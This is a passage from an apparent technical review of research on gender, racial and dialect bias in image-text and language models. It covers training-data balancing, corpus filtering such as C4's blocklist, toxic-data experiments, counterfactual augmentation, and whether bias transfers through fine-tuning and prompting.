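Girrbach and colleagues used the gender labels to test how well the data predicts a model's bias. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they looked at the matching images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much more closely a CLIP model matched the word $c$ to a set of images of women, $F$, than to a set of images of men, $M$:

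$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w,c)}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for an image and for the word. For Stable Diffusion, the measure is the number of women in the pictures generated for each kind of person.

A linear fit predicting CLIP's gender bias from the training data had an $R^2$ of 0.71 when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other collections. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63. The researchers summarise these results by saying that the data predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias.

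$R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. A high value means a model's bias towards women is strongest for the words that appear with women most often in the data. It doesn't measure how much of the bias the data caused, or how much balancing the data would remove. In the invented example below, the data predicts the bias of all three models perfectly, so each has an $R^2$ of 1.

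| Kind of person | Women in the data | Women in model 1's pictures | Women in model 2's pictures | Women in model 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Client | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Nurse | 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Model 1 copies the data, model 2 exaggerates its differences, and model 3 shows too few women in every role. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of image generators, explains why such exaggeration is hard to measure in practice. The captions in Stable Diffusion's training data differ from the prompts people type, so it is unclear which images should be the baseline for a prompt such as "lawyer".

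The prediction is also imprecise for any single word. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the typical error is 60% as large as the typical spread between words, so a developer could use the data to find the broad pattern but not to forecast the result for one occupation.

Some of the unexplained 30 to 40% must reflect labelling errors, and some probably reflects indirect links, so it does not all come from the model. If "captain" often appears with "ship", and "ship" often appears with men, a model could link captains with men even if few captions mention a captain beside a man. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

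The fit can't show that this particular dataset caused the bias, either. The statistics from LAION-400M predicted the bias of the Stable Diffusion models about as well as they predicted CLIP's, even though the Stable Diffusion models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection. The LAION-400M statistics may just describe web images in general. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

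### Models trained on different datasets

Comparing models trained on different data can bring us closer to the cause of the bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how strongly each model linked one group with pleasant words and images and another with unpleasant ones. The choice of dataset had a clear effect on this bias, but the type of model, the number of parameters and the amount of data did not.

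Ghate and colleagues compared models trained on other datasets with models trained on CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on most of the other large datasets had bias scores about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations higher. Models trained on DFN, for which a neural network had selected the best image-caption pairs, scored 0.61 standard deviations higher. The researchers conclude that filters meant to improve a model's performance also tend to increase its bias.

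That conclusion is less certain than the finding that datasets matter. Eight of the 26 tests don't involve social groups. They measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. Models that perform better on ordinary tasks tend to score higher on these eight tests, which seems to reflect competence more than prejudice. The analysis of datasets pooled all 26 tests, so some of DFN's higher score may come from models that are better at ordinary tasks.

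### An algorithm for balancing captioned images

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, changed the data deliberately and trained more than 150 models to see what happened. Their algorithm reduces representation bias and association bias together, by deciding which image-caption pairs to keep:

1. Record the perceived gender and occupation in each pair twice, once from the image with a classifier and once from the caption with a word search.
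2. Choose a target share $\pi_k$ for each group $k$.
3. Give every pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, so that the weighted data meets the two conditions below as nearly as possible.
4. Among the weights that do this, prefer those closest to the overall share of pairs to keep, which was 90%.
5. Keep each pair with a probability equal to its weight.

With $s_k$ equal to 1 when a pair shows group $k$, $y_r$ equal to 1 when it carries occupation label $r$, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ as small tolerances, the conditions are

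$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

The left condition sets each group's share of the whole dataset to its target. The right condition sets the same share within each occupation, so that occupation no longer predicts gender.

In the earlier invented example, where 80 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women were pilots, one solution is to drop 60 of the male pilots and 60 of the women who aren't pilots. This removes 6% of the data and leaves 940 images of men and 940 of women, with 20 pilots in each group. The algorithm finds its weights by working through the pairs one at a time and adjusting a penalty for each condition, so it can handle billions of pairs and many overlapping groups.

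Recording the image and the caption separately can reveal a bias that merging them would hide. In the researchers' example of eight pairs, gender and occupation look unrelated if a label counts whenever it appears in either source, but their correlation has an absolute value above 0.5 within the images alone and within the captions alone. A CLIP model has a separate part for each source, so it would be exposed to both correlations.

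### Switching between original and balanced data

The researchers trained each of the main models on one billion pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images. Some models used only the original data or only the balanced data, while others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of their training. The researchers ran every schedule three times with different random seeds.

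They measured representation bias on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, most of which show no people. For each photograph, they had the model choose between "man" and "woman" and took the difference between the two probabilities. Because most of the photographs give no evidence of gender, the difference should average about zero for an unbiased model. They measured association bias by comparing how readily the model matched each occupation to photographs of men and of women.

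| Schedule | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced for 10%, then original | Mostly follows the original data | Small reduction |
| Original for 90%, then balanced | Mostly follows the balanced data | Small reduction |
| Balanced for 90%, then original | Mostly follows the original data | Larger reduction |
| Original for 10%, then balanced | Mostly follows the balanced data | Larger reduction |

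Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model saw last, even when that data made up only a tenth of its training. Association bias depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data, and the order of the data made no clear difference. A possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a general lean towards "man" is a single tendency that can change quickly, while the model's links between gender and many occupations depend on much more of what it has learned.

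Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend training on balanced data from the outset, because balancing late reduces association bias less. Starting early helps with associations because the model trains on balanced data for longer. The results don't show that data seen early has more influence than data seen later. Starting early offers little protection against representation bias, which largely returned when a model spent the last tenth of its training on the original data. A team that balances its corpus but later updates the model with unfiltered web images could therefore lose much of the benefit.

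"Late" in this experiment also left room for a lot of training. A tenth of the training was 100 million image-text pairs, far more than most developers use to adapt a finished model.

### Proxies and accuracy

Even when gender is balanced across occupations, a model can learn to associate the two indirectly. A cockpit looks like other machinery, so if machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data, the model may still link pilots with men. The team therefore tried a stricter version that also removed the correlation between gender and about 40 *proxies*, which were objects and settings suggested by a language model, such as briefcases, computers and gyms.

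The proxies helped with representation bias, especially in models that used longer lists of numbers and trained on more data. But association bias was worse with the proxies than when only gender and occupation were balanced. The algorithm probably could not meet so many conditions at once, so it met the original ones less well. The researchers add that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can sometimes strengthen the remaining link between gender and occupation, and nobody can be sure a list is complete.

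After balancing, the models could still tell men and women apart, which they need to do to match captions about mothers and fathers to images. They became better at classifying images but worse at finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

The researchers traced both effects to the number of people left in the data. Balancing removed about 10% of all pairs but around 25% of the "adult" labels. Classification tests contain few people, while about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard test of caption matching, have captions that mention people. Dropping pictures of people at random produced the same gains and losses. In an early trial, keeping the pairs and replacing words such as "she" with neutral ones had much less effect on accuracy.

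### How much bias survived on balanced data

The losses in accuracy disappeared in a later test that improved both the data and the model. The researchers removed pairs whose captions fitted the image poorly, and trained SigLIP on ten billion pairs, with and without balancing. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data with proxies |
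|---|---|---|
| Widest occupation gap, FairFace photographs | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Widest occupation gap, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Widest occupation gap, MIAP photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet images classified correctly without examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO images with a correct caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

The researchers measured the gaps by showing the model one man and one woman and asking which had a given occupation. A gap of 38.8 points means that, for the most skewed occupation, the model chose one sex about 69% of the time. After balancing, that figure was still about 65%. The three gaps shrank by between 12% and 28%, although the model had trained on balanced data throughout.

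This is the strongest evidence here against relying on early work alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call data balancing insufficient for fair behaviour and recommend combining it with changes during and after training. They say earlier image-recognition research reached a similar conclusion, citing *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, a 2019 paper by Tianlu Wang and colleagues. Balancing gender and occupation without the proxies might have narrowed the gaps further, but Alabdulmohsin's team did not report that version for SigLIP.

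### Balancing in a released model

Some of the same researchers later used the balancing method in a family of models that Google DeepMind released for general use. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied it throughout training on 40 billion examples and compared the new models' representation bias with that of earlier models.

| Size of model | Earlier model | SigLIP 2 |
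|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| 303 million parameters | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| 400 million parameters, both versions multilingual | 37.3% | 7.2% |

A figure of 35.5% means the model ranked "men" above "women" for about 85.5% of random images, and 7.3% means it did so for about 57%.

Besides balancing, SigLIP 2 also introduced new training objectives and more text in languages other than English. The added languages probably don't explain the lower bias, because the earlier model in the last row was also multilingual and had the highest bias of the three. The new objectives could still be a cause.

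Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models have less representation bias, but among the earlier models in the table, bias hardly varied with size. The smallest SigLIP 2 models went through an extra final stage, in which another model helped choose their training examples. The data a model sees last strongly affects its representation bias, so this stage may have brought some of the bias back, though nobody has reported testing this.

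The study has no results for association bias, the kind that early balancing is supposed to help most, but it did measure how much better the models recognised household objects from rich homes than from poor ones. For the model with 303 million parameters, this gap fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points, so balancing for gender did little or nothing to reduce other kinds of inequality.

No later experiment on image-text models seems to have repeated the switch between original and balanced data. The closest recent work, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), studied small language models trained only on text. Models whose text was balanced by gender before training avoided the steady growth in bias that the others showed, but the experiment did not include late balancing for comparison.

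### When CLIP becomes part of another system

All these results describe the CLIP model itself. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's bias persists when developers build the model into a system that answers questions about images and writes captions. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each one to the same language model through a small network. They trained only this network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images.

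The researchers compared the bias of the original CLIP models with that of the finished systems in 28 ways, using several measures of each. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. The systems had also become more alike, with the average similarity between how two models represented the same images rising from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. Ramos and colleagues conclude that adapting different CLIP models to one fixed language model makes them converge, so that the bias from pretraining becomes largely irrelevant.

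This seems to contradict the advice to balance data from the start, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | The training data | The choice of finished CLIP model |
| What they tested | CLIP on its own | A language model that receives images through CLIP |
| Later training | The same task on different data | New tasks on the same data for every model |
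| Bias measured | Lean towards "man", and links with occupations | Differences in accuracy, and links between groups and answers |

None of the ten models had trained on balanced data. All had trained on English-language parts of LAION-5B. Since the dataset seems to matter far more than a model's type or size, the ten may have shared most of their associations, which would leave little difference between them to carry over.

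The sample was also small. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.5 would produce one that large only about three times in ten. The original measurements were unstable too. One model that ranked among the least biased for gender overall was the most biased on photographs with guitars. Such noise weakens any correlation. Still, most of the 28 correlations were weak, which is hard to reconcile with bias carrying over strongly and generally.

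Other studies that Ramos and colleagues review suggest that the data used after pretraining often determines the finished model's bias. Wang and Russakovsky found in 2023 that a pretrained vision model's bias carried over when the data for adapting it was scarce or itself biased. Also in 2023, Cabello and colleagues found no effect of pretraining bias in another type of image-text model, and researchers have reported similar results for language models. But finished systems that converge aren't necessarily fair, because ten systems can converge on the same bias, whether it comes from the language model or from the data used to connect it.

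When to balance the data therefore depends on how people will use the model. A company that uses CLIP directly to search or sort photographs gets whatever associations CLIP learned in pretraining, so it has reason to want a model trained on balanced data throughout. A developer who connects CLIP to a language model should put at least as much effort into the data for that later step. To find out whether early balancing still helps such a developer, researchers would have to adapt two CLIP models in the same way, differing only in whether their pretraining data was balanced, and compare the results.

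## Filtering and rebalancing training text, and what survives in the finished model

Developers of language models have too much text to read, so they select it mostly with automatic filters. Each filter is a design decision, and it drops some people's writing more often than other people's. Developers can also rewrite text to balance it. Filtering and rewriting help only if their effects last through further training and prompting, because most people use a model after both. The CLIP experiments did not settle whether such effects last in image-text models. Researchers have tested this more often in language models, with results that seem to contradict each other.

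### How web pages become a training corpus

Many text corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google trained its T5 models on C4, an English corpus drawn from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published C4 at three stages of filtering: 1.1 billion pages after a check for English, 395 million after most of the cleaning, and 365 million after a filter removed pages containing forbidden words.

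| Step | Typical rule | What it tends to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Source choice | Take one web archive, or selected sites | People whose countries host few websites |
| Language detection | Keep pages that a classifier rates as English (at least 99% likely, for C4) | English that differs from the standard |
| Fixed rules | Drop short pages and lines without closing punctuation | Chat, lyrics, captions |
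| Word blocklist | Drop any page with a listed word | Pages on sexuality and health, some dialects |
| Quality classifier | Keep pages that resemble chosen reference text | Informal writing |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop pages that score as offensive | Some dialects, mentions of minorities |
| Removal of duplicates | Keep one copy of repeated text | Much-copied text |

The choice of source already leaves out many English speakers. In a sample of 175,000 C4 URLs, 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. The true gap is probably smaller, because many websites use servers abroad.

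Quality filters rely on some standard of good writing. *AboutMe* (2024), which examined ten filters for quality and English, describes two approaches. Some filters score a page by its similarity to reference text that the developer considers good, and others apply thresholds for length, repetition and the frequency of symbols or common words.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts toxicity filters by whether they block web addresses, search for listed words or use a classifier. DeepMind used Google SafeSearch, which mainly screens out pornography, for its Gopher model. The makers of Dolma, an open corpus, trained classifiers to recognise hate and sexual content. A commercial classifier can be more accurate than a word list, but outsiders can't reproduce its decisions.

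Removing duplicates can greatly shrink a corpus. OpenAI combined it with a similarity filter to cut GPT-3's Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Dodge and colleagues did not measure whose writing deduplication removes from C4. Deduplication removes text because it is repeated, not because of its style, so it need not disadvantage any dialect, though this is a guess.

### What a blocklist removed from C4

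C4's blocklist began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the page is about. The list removed 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, so the pages it removed were, on average, more than three times as long as those it kept. Longer pages have more chances to include a listed word, so legal and medical documents are at particular risk of removal.

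Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. In that small sample, most of the pages removed were of the kind the filter was meant to remove, but many were not.

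To compare dialects, they used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web corpora with blocklists. They point out that hateful text often contains no listed word, and that some slurs are much less offensive when members of the targeted group use them.

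### African American English in later corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. The share of pages containing it varied about 200-fold from corpus to corpus.

| Corpus | Pages classified as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
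| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

Their counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of these pages from C4, close to the earlier 42%. All the shares are much smaller than the African American share of the American population, but that population share is a doubtful target because not all African Americans speak this variety, and those who do may write web pages in mainstream English.

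Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, quality and toxicity filters on text from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave African American English a lower average score than white mainstream English, which makes African American English more likely to be removed. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using formal text as a reference doesn't always produce this bias.

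Errors by the dialect classifier are a serious problem for all these figures. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the C4 texts that it had picked out as African American English and often found no trace of the dialect. They agreed with the classifier less often as its ratings rose, finding features of the dialect in 45% of texts rated 50 to 60% likely to be African American English, but in only 23% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The test of 16 filters used texts rated at least 80% likely, so some filters may have given low scores to junk that any developer would want to remove.

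The basic finding probably holds. A separate program that detects grammatical features, such as "He be driving", found every feature less often after the blocklist was applied than before. But the size of each gap is uncertain, and a team should have speakers of a dialect check a sample before trusting a classifier's count.

Including more pages in the dialect would not necessarily represent its speakers better. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing its features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. Between 12% and 15% of the classifier's selection overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. Loosening the filters would mostly bring back lyrics and advertising, so a developer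 who wants natural speech has to look for better sources.

### Two experiments with toxic text

Toxicity filters remove abusive text from training data in the expectation that the model will then produce less of it. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), filtering reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity and at generalising. The survey also reports that other researchers had found that detoxifying training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minorities.

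Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding abusive text to the training data instead of filtering it out, then correcting the model afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

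Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores ideas. A model represents a feature of text, such as being toxic, roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. With $v_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, at length 1, the *entanglement* of that feature is its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

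If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informality, pushing a model away from toxic text also pushes it away from informal text. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as researchers added examples of it.

The results from the real models were consistent with this, though the direct evidence is modest. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal numbers recognised toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the version with 25% 4chan text. The larger effect appeared when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. One of their methods, *steering*, finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in 30 of the model's components and shifts the numbers away from it as the model writes.

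The table shows results for prompts that tend to provoke abuse. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
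| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the C4 model, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. The difference is clearest in the last row, where the same further training left the 4chan model less than half as toxic as the C4 model, with almost no damage to general ability. The results for steering are less clear-cut because it damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave similar toxicity at a similar loss. On a second set of prompts, about 13 minority groups, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic in that comparison (8.2 against 19.8).

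These results count against simple removal because a filter deletes examples from which a model could learn what to avoid. Longpre and colleagues had found this drawback in models that were not later corrected, and Li and colleagues show that it can outweigh the benefit of filtering when a developer does correct the model. Filtering also removes harmless text by and about minorities.

The case for keeping everything is much weaker. The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan and less well above that, but Li and colleagues expect the right amount to differ for other models. Anyone who obtains the model without steering gets the more toxic version, which matters if the developer publishes the weights. Adding 4chan text also gave little protection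 against deliberate attacks beyond what steering alone provided. With strong steering, attackers got harmful answers to 38.5% of 200 prompts from the 4chan model and 46% from the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment also measures average toxicity rather than bias in the sense of a difference between groups, so the remaining abuse could fall mostly on one group. And because blocklists mainly delete text other than 4chan posts, the experiment doesn't show what a model would gain from keeping the medical pages they remove.

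### Swapping "he" and "she"

A developer can add what is missing instead of removing text. *Counterfactual data augmentation* creates a copy of a sentence in which only the group mentioned changes. For example, "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer." If both versions are equally common, the job no longer predicts the pronoun.

The two-sided form keeps each original sentence alongside its gender-swapped copy. With 90 sentences about male developers and 10 about female ones, it produces 100 of each. The one-sided form replaces originals with swapped copies, so the corpus stays the same size. In this example, the team would swap 40 of the 90 sentences about male developers to reach 50 of each.

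Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a pipeline around the one-sided form. It has four steps:

1. A language model proposes words that name each group, such as "bride" and "groom", and a person checks them.
2. A program counts those words and calculates how unevenly the groups appear.
3. Language models look for sentences that state a stereotype, rate how strongly each is worded, and mark the strongest for deletion.
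4. The pipeline swaps words in some of the remaining sentences. A careful version skips historical and political sentences, has a language model choose most of the substitutes, and checks the grammar and facts of the result.

With $M$ groups and $s_g$ as group $g$'s share of the counted words, the measure of unevenness is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\left| s_g - \frac{1}{M} \right|$$

For two groups, this equals the representation bias measured against a target of half each. The test corpus, about 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia, had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. Male words made up 71.6% of these gendered words, so $D$ was 0.216.

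| Attribute and version | $D$ before | $D$ after | Correct decisions in 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple swap | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful swap | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple swap | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age, careful swap | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple swap | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful swap | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the careful version of word swapping improved the balance and made fewer mistakes. For age and religion, a team has to choose between balanced text and text that makes sense. Writers use "she" in sentences that have nothing to do with gender, but they rarely mention that someone is Buddhist unless it matters, so swapping in another religion usually produces nonsense.

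The simple version probably overcorrected for gender, because it swaps half the eligible sentences regardless of the starting balance. Converting half the male words would leave about 532,000 female words and 296,000 male ones, a $D$ of 0.14 in favour of female words. $D$ ignores direction, so a score of 0.121 can look like a partial success when female words now outnumber male ones.

### What the balanced text did to models

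Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on the gender-balanced text. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the original, unbalanced text. Many earlier studies had left out that comparison and credited any improvement over the pretrained model to the balancing.

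The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Test | Best value | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on carefully balanced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| BBQ, gender questions | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (hurtful completions) | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag (general ability) | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

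Bias fell on all four tests after fine-tuning on balanced text. But ordinary fine-tuning on biased text reduced it more on three of them and almost as much on the fourth, so the results don't show that balancing caused the reduction. The smaller models gave similarly mixed results.

The researchers also wrote a simpler test, in which each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a [...]" for ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male, 100 times each. Their scores convert to the following shares of female completions, with the difference between the two kinds of job in brackets.

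| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on carefully balanced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 78% and 36% (42) | 85% and 29% (55) | 95% and 65% (30) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 73% and 25% (48) | 72% and 19% (53) | 87% and 51% (36) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71% and 21% (50) | 60% and 20% (40) | 74% and 47% (27) |

Görge and colleagues describe this as success with the male stereotypes and over-correction with the female ones. The bracketed differences suggest a more favourable reading, because in all three models the link between job and gender was at least 30% weaker after fine-tuning on balanced text than after fine-tuning on the original. However, the models also wrote about women more often for every job. In the terms used for CLIP, association bias fell while a new lean towards one group appeared. The team used a fixed random seed, so the figures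 don't show how much another training run would differ.

### Whether the method, the fine-tuning or the benchmarks failed

All three are partly responsible. The method replaced men with women but not women with men, so the models were given sentences about female engineers but none about male nurses. Nothing contradicted the stereotypes of jobs such as nursing as female. A team could fix this by swapping in both directions within each occupation.

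The fine-tuning dataset had 18.7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the models were pretrained on. Deleting stereotypes from so little text can't remove the ones a model has already learned. Fine-tuning must still have had some effect, because scores on the job test moved in the same direction in all three models. But it also changes a model's scores in ways unrelated to balance, as the comparison with the original text showed.

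The benchmarks are therefore the most likely reason for the inconsistent scores. CrowS-Pairs has many faulty items, and the four tests measure different things, from hurtful completions to answers about ambiguous situations. None directly measures how often men and women appear in otherwise identical sentences, which is what the swap changed. A developer who balances occupations should first test for bias about occupations, then use broader benchmarks to look for side effects.

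None of this shows what would happen if a developer balanced the text before pretraining. Görge and colleagues recommend starting at that stage where possible, but they couldn't test it because training a large model from scratch was too expensive.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer variant meant to produce more natural sentences. The researchers had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then dropped the sentences with the highest uncertainty under the smaller target model. They report less gender bias than with ordinary swapping, and no loss of fluency, in five models of up to about a billion parameters. Their baselines don't include a model fine-tuned on the same news text without swaps, so the study doesn't separate the effect of balancing from that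 of fine-tuning. The study also relies on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for much of its evidence.

### Bias transfer after fine-tuning

In 2022, Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in a pretrained model had little effect on bias in the classifiers they fine-tuned from it. They therefore found little support for what they named the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that a pretrained model's biases carry over to everything built from it. If the hypothesis were true, cleaning the pretraining text would be the most efficient remedy.

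Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on the same two tasks and got much the same result. They used BERT, a model with 110 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words. One task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The other was to label comments by Wikipedia editors as toxic or not.

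For occupations, they measured bias before fine-tuning by how strongly BERT linked each job with "she" instead of "he". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier recognised the job correctly in women's and men's biographies. They then added random noise to the pretrained model's word representations, or replaced the model with one that had no pretraining. The bias of the finished classifiers mostly stayed the same.

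They also fitted an equation to find out which source of bias mattered more:

$$\log \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u + \beta_2 \pi$$

TPR is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it, $u$ is the pretrained model's bias for that occupation, and $\pi$ is the share of the occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that are about women. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was larger than the estimate of $\beta_1$. This comparison is rough because $\pi$ lies between 0 and 1 while $u$ is a difference in log-probabilities. The coefficients therefore partly reflect the units, and the experiments with disturbed models are better evidence.

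Even so, equalising the number of women and men in each occupation in the fine-tuning data made no difference to bias and, as with CLIP, left the proxies for gender in place. Bias fell only when Baksi and colleagues deleted the 75 common words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" and "she".

The results on the Wikipedia task partly support the hypothesis rejected in the paper's title. When the researchers deleted every mention of words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning comments, bias fell in the model without pretraining but not in the pretrained one. BERT had apparently learned from web text that "gay" is often an insult, and it classified the word on its own as toxic. Fine-tuning data can override a pretrained association only if it includes relevant examples.

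An older experiment suggests that reductions in bias can also survive further fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a similar model to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on the names of groups. They then fine-tuned it again, without the penalty, on new examples from the same source. The resulting model wrongly flagged 18.6% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 24.7% for a model fine-tuned in both stages without the penalty and 16.0% for one fine-tuned only once, with the penalty. Jin and colleagues also report benefits when the second task differed from the first. Unlike adding noise to BERT, which taught it nothing, their first stage taught the model something directly relevant to the later task.

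### Bias transfer through prompts

Many people now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this kind of adaptation on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

They used the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, each with two occupations that a pronoun might refer to. For each occupation $o$, they calculated

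$$b_o = \Pr(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{he}) - \Pr(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{she})$$

They measured $b_o$ first from the probabilities that each model gave to the continuations, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts, with and without worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of values had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when they varied the examples in the prompt, even if all the examples contradicted the stereotypes. Questions about other attributes gave a wider range of correlations.

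| Attribute | Lowest correlation before and after prompting |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

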